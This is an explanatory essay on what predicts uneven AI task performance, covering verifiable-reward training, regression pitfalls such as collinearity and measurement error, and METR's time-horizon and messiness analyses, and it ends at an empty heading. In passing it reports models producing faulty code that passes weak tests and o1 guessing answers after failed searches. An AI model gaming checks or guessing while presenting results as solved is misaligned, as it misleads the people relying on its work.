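# Disentangling correlated predictors of AI task performance

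## The candidate explanations for uneven AI performance

Large language models do some kinds of work far better than others. They have improved rapidly at software and competition mathematics, and more slowly at fiction, strategy and everyday common sense. The pattern has little to do with what people find hard. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this kind of intelligence "jagged". In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he remarked that a leading model might rework a 100,000-line codebase and then advise someone who wants to wash a car to walk to the car wash because it is only 50 meters away.

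Coding is the usual example of a task AI does well, and there are at least four possible explanations. A computer can run a program and check the result, the internet holds a great deal of code, AI companies put effort into coding tools because they can sell them, and most programming jobs break up into small steps. Because coding has all four advantages, AI's success at it can't show which of them mattered. Competition mathematics presents a similar problem, since it has answer keys, published solutions and prestige as a test of AI. The correct explanation affects how soon AI is likely to improve in other fields. If easy checking matters most, AI will lag at legal work until somebody finds a way to check that work automatically, but if developers' effort matters most, it will lag only until they decide to pay for the work needed to improve it.

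### How models learn

*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists three stages of training that all the labs used at the start of 2025, and a fourth that they added during the year. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual continuations more probable. Nobody grades the quality of its output. What the model learns depends on what the text contains and how often. The next two stages turn this text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that a second model estimates people would probably prefer.

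The fourth stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), whose rise the software developer Simon Willison (2025) dates to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the passing attempts more likely in future. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains, and gives a formula for the training objective. Written as a quantity to maximize, it is

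$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y,y^*)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's attempt, $y^*$ is the reference answer, and the first term is the checker's average score. The second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage. Because a fixed rule awards the score, the model cannot learn to exploit the errors of a second model. It can still produce attempts that pass the check without being correct, such as faulty code that passes weak tests.

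The checker can reward only what the model sometimes gets right. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) lists group relative policy optimization as one of the usual training methods. The model attempts the same question several times, and training favors the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A checker is therefore of little use until pretraining has made the model able to succeed at the task some of the time, so the effect of checkability depends on the pretraining data.

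### Four mechanisms

Verifiability means how cheaply and reliably someone, or some program, can check a finished result. The best-known statement of its importance comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the observation that checking is often much easier than solving, as with a sudoku, and sometimes much harder: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

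1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

When these hold, training can make many small adjustments to the model, each based on a lot of information. This is a sound explanation of why RLVR works where it does. Wei's historical evidence is weaker. He points out that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that almost every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four properties, because one without them would struggle to catch on. The record therefore contains hardly any hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

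People can also make a task more verifiable. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a thorough test suite does the same for code. Companies are more likely to pay someone to write the key or the tests where they expect a return, which makes verifiability harder to separate from commercial value.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy went further than Wei by calling verifiability the "most predictive feature" of whether AI will automate a task. His conditions are that the model can practice the task by starting over, making many attempts efficiently, and getting an automatic reward for each. On tasks that don't meet these conditions, the model has to rely on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from elsewhere.

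Data abundance is the amount of relevant human-made material available for training, and it affects performance first of all through pretraining. A model trained on millions of Python programs has seen most common problems along with their solutions. Checkable tasks often have plenty of data, so the effects of checkability and data abundance are hard to separate even in a careful test. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and checks that the output is identical to the original's. But the originals are open-source programs, so their code was probably in the models' pretraining data. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on some that did. This suggests to Epoch AI that memorization was not the main factor, though the group cannot rule out that it contributed.

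A third candidate is developer targeting, in which AI companies deliberately try to improve their models' performance on a kind of task. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a company that knows which task it wants to improve on can generate synthetic examples or buy similar tasks from vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge. Targeting therefore affects the model through data, training environments or both.

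Karpathy's own view moved in this direction, and by April 2026 he was explaining jaggedness as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example was chess, where performance improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes the improvement to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a lot of chess data to pretraining, although he is recalling something he read online. Chess was just as verifiable before the improvement, so if the story is right, verifiability cannot explain the change. Karpathy also posted a summary of the talk, drafted by a language model, that includes a rough formula: capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Multiplying the factors implies that any one near zero cancels the others, which is a much stronger claim than that all four help. Economic value also seems out of place as a separate term, since it presumably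 works by attracting training attention.

The formula leaves out decomposability, which is how far a task splits into short steps that a worker can do one after another. Decomposability matters mostly while the model is working. An agent, a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, can consider only a limited amount of information at once, and a long job made of small, nearly independent pieces never exceeds that limit. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that real projects do not divide so neatly, because they require high-level skills that people apply throughout the working day and that don't appear on any to-do list.

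### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives the most specific recent description of where AI does well: software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimates that public models, as of March 2026, have a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, meaning that they have a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human expert that long. He thinks this time horizon is about 20 times longer than the one on the task suite of METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents. He had expected it to be about four times longer.

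This description may be accurate, though a later test on METR's own tasks found little support for it. As an explanation, it combines several causes. Software has abundant training data, and AI developers target it heavily. Greenblatt defines "little novel ideation" as needing only ideas already on the internet, so the phrase partly describes training data as well as the task. He also says these tasks go well because the agent can usually improve its work piece by piece, which is close to decomposability.

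Being easy to verify helps in two ways. The company can train on the task, and the agent can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails. Greenblatt has the impression that the second matters a great deal: performance seems to drop more between tasks the agent can check and tasks only the trainer can check than between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. His own trials also suggest that being easy to check is not enough. On two huge software projects, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was just as easy to check, they made perhaps a week's progress, mostly because they lacked good ideas. These are one person's estimates on a handful of undisclosed tasks, and the research task started from something already well optimized.

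A commenter on the forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thinks that ease of delegation, more than reinforcement learning, explains the longest successes. Suppose a large team rebuilt a program, with each person staying only a few days. Each could pick a failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write the missing piece and rerun the tests to make sure nothing else broke. The team might well finish, and its code would probably have the same faults as the AI's, with poor quality and many mistakes wherever the tests did not reach. On this view the tasks are long only in total, and the model's real horizon may be a few days. Greenblatt broadly agreed but added that an agent with a horizon of a week in this sense could still speed up AI research a lot.

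### Prediction, cause and intervention

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three different questions. The first is what predicts success today. A manager deciding which work to give an agent needs only this, and "software with good tests" may be an excellent predictor even if the tests themselves contribute nothing. The second is what caused the success, which concerns the models' history. For example, would they be good at Python if the tests had existed but the public code had not? The third is what would raise performance if someone changed it now.

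The factor that best explains current performance may not be the one that would most improve it. Public code may be the main reason models are good at programming, yet adding more might help little today. A company might also get large gains by building automatic checks in a field that has none, even though checks explain none of that field's current performance. Karpathy's advice to company founders, to look for valuable and checkable domains that the big labs have neglected, relies on this possibility. Wei's law is mainly a claim about what training can achieve, while "most predictive feature" is, taken literally, only a claim about prediction.

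One cause may also act through another. If developers target coding because it is easy to check, a comparison that holds targeting fixed will leave out the part of verifiability's effect that comes through targeting.

Performance can also affect how verifiable a task appears. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from a three-year span the same assignment, which was to reproduce a published experiment in AI safety. Almost every attempt until GPT-5 failed when graded as correct or incorrect, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The paper argues that the task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards in 2023, because the attempts were too far from correct for a check to separate better from worse. This is one task, and someone could have written the same 14 requirements in 2023. But people who rate tasks for verifiability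 seldom write the checklist first, so their ratings may partly reflect what models can already do.

### Where the explanations come apart

The table rates nine kinds of task on the four candidates. The ratings are illustrative, rough judgments that rest on no measurement.

| Kind of task | Verifiability | Data abundance | Developer targeting | Decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python coding with tests | High | High | High | High |
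| Proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics | High | Low | High | High |
| Coding in a rare language such as Ada | High | Low | Low | High |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar rules | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Operating a computer by its screen | High | Low | High | High |
| Legal drafting | Low | High | High | High |
| Fiction | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Customer service | Low | Low | High | High |
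| Long-term business strategy | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Python and business strategy show the usual pattern, in which the ratings rise and fall together (collinearity). The other rows don't follow this pattern. Ada is useful because the same tests work in any language. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has models rebuild each of 15 programs in both Ada and a mainstream language, usually Go, with three attempts at each version. Unfamiliar puzzles have only checkability in their favor until a puzzle format becomes a popular benchmark and developers start training on it. Lean started with little human-written material, but because a computer can certify every correct proof, developers can add a model's own successes to the training data, so the "low" rating may not last.

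Rating a factor as high or low also hides differences in kind. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, and one commenter there expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. Similarly, the table rates data as "high" for both Python and legal drafting, but much less is available for legal drafting. Programmers publish whole projects with their tests and revision histories, while law firms keep most of their drafts and negotiations private. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability, even though it is the only factor on which their ratings differ.

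## Why a few domains cannot separate correlated causes

The usual statistical tool for separating causes that occur together is multiple regression. Instead of comparing two kinds of task, a researcher scores many tasks on all four candidates and estimates how success changes with each score while the other three stay the same. The simplest version is

$$Y_{id}=\beta_0+\beta_V V_{id}+\beta_A A_{id}+\beta_T T_{id}+\beta_S S_{id}+u_d+\varepsilon_{id}$$

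Here $Y_{id}$ is a model's success rate on task $i$ in domain $d$, such as software or law. $V$, $A$, $T$ and $S$ are the task's scores for verifiability, data abundance, developer targeting and decomposability. Each slope, such as $\beta_V$, is the difference in success that goes with a one-unit increase in that score when the other three stay the same, and $\beta_0$ is the expected success rate for a task that scores zero on all four. The term $u_d$ covers anything else that makes all tasks in a domain easier or harder, and $\varepsilon_{id}$ covers what is particular to a single task. If each result is only pass or fail, researchers usually model the odds of passing instead, but they run into the same problems.

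Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. A researcher can read $\beta_V$ as an effect only if the influences in $u_d$ and $\varepsilon_{id}$ are unrelated to verifiability. That is a strong assumption, and even where it holds, the data may contain too little information to estimate four separate slopes.

### Predictors that rise and fall together

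O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, gives a formula that shows how much uncertainty collinearity adds. The variance of an estimated slope $b_j$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(b_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-R_j^2)\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance in success that the predictors don't explain. The sum in the denominator is larger when the predictor varies more across tasks. $R_j^2$ is the share of the predictor's variation that the other predictors explain, and $1/(1-R_j^2)$ is the variance inflation factor. At $R_j^2=0.9$ the factor is 10, so the standard error, the square root of the variance, is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated predictors.

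Suppose verifiability adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, and the standard error would be 5 points if the predictors were uncorrelated. A 95% interval centered on the true effect would then run from about 10 to 30 points. With the standard error inflated by correlation, the interval would run from about −11 to 51 points, which includes both a negative effect and one more than twice the true effect.

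The combined effect of two correlated predictors is much easier to estimate than their separate effects. If the predictors are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference between their slopes is about six times that of the sum. A researcher may therefore know that AI performs much better on tasks with both properties than on tasks with neither, but have little idea how much each property contributes. The regression can still predict performance well on new tasks, as long as the properties are correlated in the same way.

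O'Brien thinks it is a mistake to distrust a regression just because its inflation factor is above 10, or even above 4, as many researchers do. Other terms in the formula for an estimate's standard error, such as the sample size and the share of variation explained, can offset collinearity. In one of his examples, a regression on 100 cases has an inflation factor of only 1.25, its predictors explain 40% of the outcome's variation, and its estimate is 3 times its standard error. Another regression has an inflation factor of 20, but it has 397 cases and its predictors explain 90% of the variation. Its estimate is more precise, at 3.67 times its standard error. By the same formula, ten times as many tasks would offset an inflation factor of 10. But the added tasks must supply independent information, and tasks from the same few domains may supply very little.

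### Five domains and a perfect fit

Researchers often have only one score per domain for a property such as developer targeting. If all four predictors are scored this way, the number of domains limits what the regression can estimate. The table below contains five rows from the earlier table of task types, with 1 for high, 0 for low, and made-up success rates.

| Domain | $V$ | $A$ | $T$ | $S$ | Success |
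|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python coding with tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Proofs in Lean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Coding in Ada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Long-term business strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The model can fit the five domains' average success rates perfectly because it has five unknowns, the four slopes and the intercept. Business strategy scores zero on all four predictors, so the intercept must be 20%. Puzzles differ from strategy only in verifiability, so verifiability gets 20 points. The same subtraction gives decomposability 20 points (Ada minus puzzles), targeting 10 (Lean minus Ada), and data abundance 20 (Python minus Lean).

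The fit would be perfect with any other success rates. If models solved only 10% of the puzzles, the estimated effects would be −10 points for verifiability and 50 for decomposability. Each slope is a comparison between two domains, so the slope for verifiability includes the effect of everything else that distinguishes a puzzle from business strategy. The averages also leave no errors from which to judge how far other domains would depart from the pattern.

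### Counting tasks and counting domains

Adding domains makes a perfect fit less automatic, but the standard errors may still be far too small. Tasks from one domain tend to go well or badly together for reasons that the predictors miss, so the second task in a domain tells the researcher less than the first did. Angrist and Pischke's *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2009) gives the correction for predictors that vary only between groups of equal size. The true variance of a slope exceeds the conventional estimate by the design effect

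$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks per domain and $\rho$ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of two tasks from the same domain. With 1,000 tasks in 10 domains and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1+99\times0.2=20.8$. The 1,000 tasks count as about 48 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 4.6 times the conventional one.

A large benchmark may still be of little use for separating correlated causes if its tasks come from only a few domains. Collecting 100,000 tasks from the same 10 domains would raise the effective number of tasks only to about 50, while 1,000 tasks spread evenly across 100 domains would count as about 357.

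Education researchers have the same difficulty with schools. *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* describes a study of cash rewards for passing exams, with 4,000 students in 40 schools. Every student in a treated school was eligible, and the within-school correlation was only about 0.1, yet the default standard errors were about a third of the correct size. Clustered standard errors allow for this correlation, but they become unreliable when there are few groups. A safer method is to average the tasks in each domain and run the regression on the averages. With 10 domains and five coefficients, this leaves five degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96.

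### Causes measured with unequal accuracy

The problems described so far mostly make estimates imprecise. Measurement error can make a regression attribute most of the effect to the wrong cause, and a larger sample does not correct this bias.

Suppose success, $Y$, depends on one property, $X_1$, so that $Y=X_1+e$, where $e$ is unrelated noise. A second property, $X_2$, has no effect. Both properties have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The researcher knows $X_2$ exactly but has only a rating of $X_1$, $W=X_1+m$, where $m$ is random error. The reliability of $W$, meaning the share of its variance that comes from $X_1$, is 0.6. Since $1/(1+\operatorname{Var}(m))=0.6$, the error variance is $2/3$ and the variance of $W$ is $5/3$.

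In a large sample, least squares chooses the slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ that reproduce the covariance of each predictor with success. The covariance of $W$ with $Y$ is 1, and that of $X_2$ with $Y$ is 0.8, which gives two equations:

$$\tfrac{5}{3}b_1+0.8\,b_2=1$$
$$0.8\,b_1+b_2=0.8$$

The second equation gives $b_2=0.8-0.8b_1$. Substituting it into the first gives $1.027\,b_1=0.36$, so $b_1\approx0.35$ and $b_2\approx0.52$, whereas the true values are 1 and 0. The second slope is still larger when both are expressed per standard deviation of each measured predictor, at about 0.52 against 0.45.

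This happens because $X_2$ contains information about the true cause that the noisy rating lacks. Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, calls this effect "weight shifting" and derives it for any number of predictors. He also shows that weight can shift to a variable uncorrelated with the true cause, if that variable correlates with another irrelevant variable that is correlated with the true cause. Raising the reliability of $W$ to 0.8 in the example would restore the right order, with slopes of about 0.59 for $W$ and 0.33 for $X_2$, but the irrelevant property would still appear to matter.

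When a confounder is measured poorly, more data can make a false result look more certain. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated a summer in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. When they controlled for people's ratings of the heat, with a reliability of 0.4, instead of the recorded temperature, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each. Their calculations show that the error rate rises with sample size, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the association left by the poor control.

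Some of the four candidate explanations for AI performance are easier to measure than others. Anyone can count the public code in a programming language, but rating verifiability usually takes judgment, and companies keep most of their targeting secret. A regression may therefore give more weight to data abundance partly because it is easier to measure.

If the researcher knows how reliable each rating is, statistical methods such as structural equation models can correct for the error. In the example, subtracting the error variance from $5/3$ turns the slopes back into 1 and 0. Researchers often estimate reliability from the agreement between two raters, but this misses mistakes that both raters make. For example, both may rate a task as easy to check because they know that models already do it well.

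### Causes that produce other causes

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would still have to decide which variables to hold constant. Verifiability may improve AI performance partly by attracting developers' effort, which produces training data. There may also be direct effects that skip some of these steps.

*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the middle of this chain. It describes a system that turns public instructions for AI agents into practice tasks on the command line. The system keeps a task only if an automatic checker rejects the starting state and accepts the result of a reference solution. A model then attempted about 6,000 of these tasks, and the researchers used 1,200 of its successful attempts to train other models, which improved on a separate test of command-line work. A count of all the data those models trained on would include the 1,200 attempts,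 even though they depended on having a checker.

Some made-up numbers show what this does to a regression. Let one more unit of verifiability add 0.8 units of developer effort, and let one unit of effort add 0.5 units of data. Holding the other factors constant, let one unit of verifiability, effort and data add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to success respectively. The total effect of verifiability is then

$$0.1+(0.8\times0.2)+(0.8\times0.5\times0.5)=0.46$$

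A regression that controls for effort and data would give verifiability a coefficient of only 0.1, the part of its effect that doesn't pass through either. That coefficient correctly measures the effect verifiability would have if developers ignored it, but someone deciding whether to build automatic checks for legal work probably wants the total effect.

Health researchers often have the same problem with measures of social position. In *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, Green and Popham (2019) used a survey of 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland. They assumed that education affects occupation and that both affect income. The odds of reporting poor health were 2.43 times as high for people with little education as for others. This ratio fell to 1.64 when they controlled for occupation, and to 1.44 when they also controlled for income.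 In that last regression, education looks less important than occupation (1.99) and income (1.68). But education ranks first by estimated total effect, at 2.43, compared with 2.33 for occupation and 1.68 for income. The change in order comes entirely from the choice of controls, though the survey doesn't settle the ranking because the intervals are wide and overlap.

A single regression applies the same controls to every variable, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out. Its coefficients therefore cannot all be total effects if some of the variables cause others. If verifiability improves performance by attracting effort and data, a researcher estimating its total effect should leave out effort and data. But companies also pay people to write tests for work they have already decided to improve. In that case, targeting causes verifiability, and the researcher needs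 to control for targeting. Both probably happen, and scores from a single date cannot show which came first.

Controlling for a consequence of the suspected cause can also create a false association. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) describes this problem for a control variable that also depends on something unmeasured that affects the outcome. Developer effort could be such a variable. Companies may work on a task because it is easy to check or because it is valuable. Valuable tasks may also go better because customers supply good tools and clear instructions. Among tasks that receive equal effort, the hard-to-check ones will tend to be more valuable, and their better tools and instructions will make verifiability look less useful than it is.

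### Causes that need each other

The regression above adds the four effects, but some of them may work only in combination, as a checker does with pretraining. If success requires both a checker and enough data, removing either one removes the whole gain, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article on genetics, compares two pairs of builders. If two men both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution to the wall. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Statisticians often instead measure how much of the variation between cases goes with variation in each cause, but Lewontin objects that this share depends on which cases are in the sample.

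*The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) illustrates this with phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a genetic mutation and a diet containing a particular amino acid. On Earth almost every diet contains it, so genes explain 100% of the variation in who gets the disease. On an imaginary planet where everybody has the mutation but diets differ, diet explains 100%. The biology is the same on both planets. Doctors on Earth treat the disease by changing the diet, even though diet explains none of the variation there.

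Similarly, a benchmark of only checkable tasks could make data look like the whole explanation, and one of only data-rich tasks could do the same for checkability. A researcher can add a product term, such as $V\times A$, to let the effect of one property depend on another. Estimating every such combination for four high-or-low properties requires all 16 possible profiles, but the nine kinds of task in the earlier table cover only eight. There is a definite answer to how much success would change if one property changed while the others stayed at a stated level.

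### Tasks missing from the benchmarks

Researchers can analyze success only on tasks that someone has been able to grade. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 AI agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to US occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management work made up 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. They infer that benchmark designers prefer work with clear instructions and easily verified results.

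When a dataset contains hardly any unverifiable tasks, its range of verifiability is narrow. By O'Brien's formula, halving the standard deviation of a predictor doubles the standard error of its slope, if nothing else changes. Estimating the effect of verifiability from such data is much like estimating the effect of height on basketball success from professional players alone.

The hard-to-grade tasks in benchmarks may also be unusual. Suppose half of all tasks are easy to grade and half are valuable, with no connection between the two. Designers include every easy-to-grade task, but they pay experts to grade a difficult one only if it is valuable. In the resulting benchmark, all the hard-to-grade tasks are valuable, compared with half of the easy-to-grade ones. If developers put more effort into valuable tasks, AI will perform better on the benchmark's hard-to-grade tasks than on hard-to-grade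 tasks in general, and verifiability will appear to help less than it does.

Selection can also exaggerate the benefit. Graders may be stricter with essays than weak tests are with programs, in which case some of the difference in recorded success comes from the grading. Adding tasks of the same kinds would not correct either bias.

### Designs that vary one factor

Some data avoids the worst of these problems because one property varies while the others stay close to constant. Such variation is easiest to find within a domain. Software tasks, for instance, differ in how well tests cover them, even though they all belong to a field that AI developers target. A researcher can give each domain its own intercept (a fixed effect) so that only comparisons between tasks in the same domain affect the slopes. This removes $u_d$ and anything else that is constant within a domain.

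The tasks must still be alike in length, difficulty and familiarity, or the researcher must measure those differences well. With domain fixed effects, the researcher also cannot estimate the effect of a property that never varies within a domain. Multilevel models, which treat domain differences as random draws, can estimate it, but *Understanding, choosing, and unifying multilevel and fixed effect approaches* notes a long-standing concern that they give biased results. The bias arises when unmeasured differences between domains correlate with the predictors, as they probably do here.

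Measurement error is also a bigger problem within domains. Suppose ratings of verifiability have a reliability of 0.8 across all tasks, and only a quarter of the true variation lies within domains. If the rating errors are just as large within domains, reliability there falls to 0.5. A weak effect of verifiability among software tasks may therefore reflect unreliable ratings, or tasks that are all fairly easy to check.

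In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than the researcher change one factor and leave the others roughly fixed. For example, models can be tested on the same programs in Ada and in a common language, for which much more code is available. To attribute the gap in success to data, the researcher also has to show that Ada is not inherently harder, that its tools are as good, and that developers have not given the common language more attention. The last condition is doubtful for a language like Python. The comparison also measures the effect of data only where tests exist, and the effect might be different without them.

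A new model may do better than its predecessor in a domain that has just gained an automatic checker, but new models usually improve in many domains at once. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, companies may be buying training data for each domain separately, or the scores may share a deeper cause such as general ability. The researcher therefore needs a comparison domain without the new checker, as in difference-in-differences, and has to assume that the two domains would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

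Randomized training comes closest to a direct test. Researchers could start with copies of one pretrained model and choose at random which groups of tasks get rewards from an automatic checker and which get ordinary examples to imitate. O'Brien notes that completely uncorrelated predictors are likely only in a designed experiment. Random assignment removes any systematic link between the checker and the other properties of the tasks. The copies would need the same computing power and the same final tests. Researchers could also vary the amount of pretraining data separately, so that some copies get both extra data and checker rewards, some get only one, and some get neither. This would show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

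Random assignment does not make up for having only a few groups. *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* uses data from Tennessee's STAR experiment, which randomly assigned students to classes of different sizes. Because students in a class share a teacher, allowing for the grouping raised the standard error of the class-size effect from 0.09 to about 0.23, even with 318 classrooms. An AI experiment would need many groups of tasks, distinct enough that training on one doesn't noticeably improve another. Most affordable experiments would also use models much smaller than the leading ones, and small models may depend more on a checker or on extra data than large ones do.

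## Testing the explanations on METR's software tasks

METR's software tasks belong to a single domain, so comparing them keeps differences between fields out of the estimate. METR has also timed skilled people on most of the tasks, so researchers can test which properties make a task harder for AI than the human completion time suggests. METR staff did this in 2025 and found a clear effect of what they called messiness. In 2026, a researcher tested more specific properties with newer models and found almost no effect.

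### The time-horizon model

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each, and the other 66 were single steps that take seconds. A program scores every task. The length of a task, $t$, is usually the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. For each AI agent, the researchers then fitted a curve that predicts the probability of success from length alone:

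$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The agent's 50% time horizon is $h$, because when $t=h$ the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, agents' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

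The model borrows from item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from which questions each test-taker answered correctly. METR estimates only the agents' ability and uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. This makes the results easy to interpret, but anything else that makes a task hard for AI ends up in the prediction errors.

The horizons in the 2025 paper, now out of date, ran from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite was soon too easy for the best models as well. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that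 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which puts the doubling time on the original plot at four months.

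### What length does not explain

Length predicts success well across the whole suite but poorly for many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were all that mattered, its success rates on these tasks would have been much more similar.

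Different models also tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. After adjusting for task length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between one model's success and another's, compared with about 0.7 before that adjustment. Some property of the tasks must be responsible, but it may just be an error in the estimated human time. If the estimate for a task is too high, every model will look better than expected on it.

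Such errors are probably common. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's averages also leave out failed human attempts. Accounting for these attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly affects the doubling time. Errors in individual times matter more than the trend for a study of what makes individual tasks hard.

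### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues looked for properties that might explain the rest. Two contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 messiness factors, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation, or no ready-made way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2 and the highest was no more than 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

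On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. But success rates did not rise more slowly on messier tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner ones.

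The equal improvement is weak evidence against the idea that AI's gains come mainly on clean, checkable work, because most of the period came before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was widespread, and even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring.

The 8-point effect doesn't favor any one explanation either, because the messiness score combines factors that fit different explanations. Having no way to check an answer concerns verifiability, an unfamiliar situation suggests a lack of similar training data, and having to coordinate several things in real time makes a task harder to split up. The researchers also warn that they picked factors they expected to trouble current models, which may exaggerate the correlation. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so errors in the human times could make messiness look more important than it is.

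A small experiment in the same paper shows that even the direction of an effect can be hard to guess. METR took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones, and made the question vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file said "ARA report", and then guessed the answer.

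### Testing 25 properties separately

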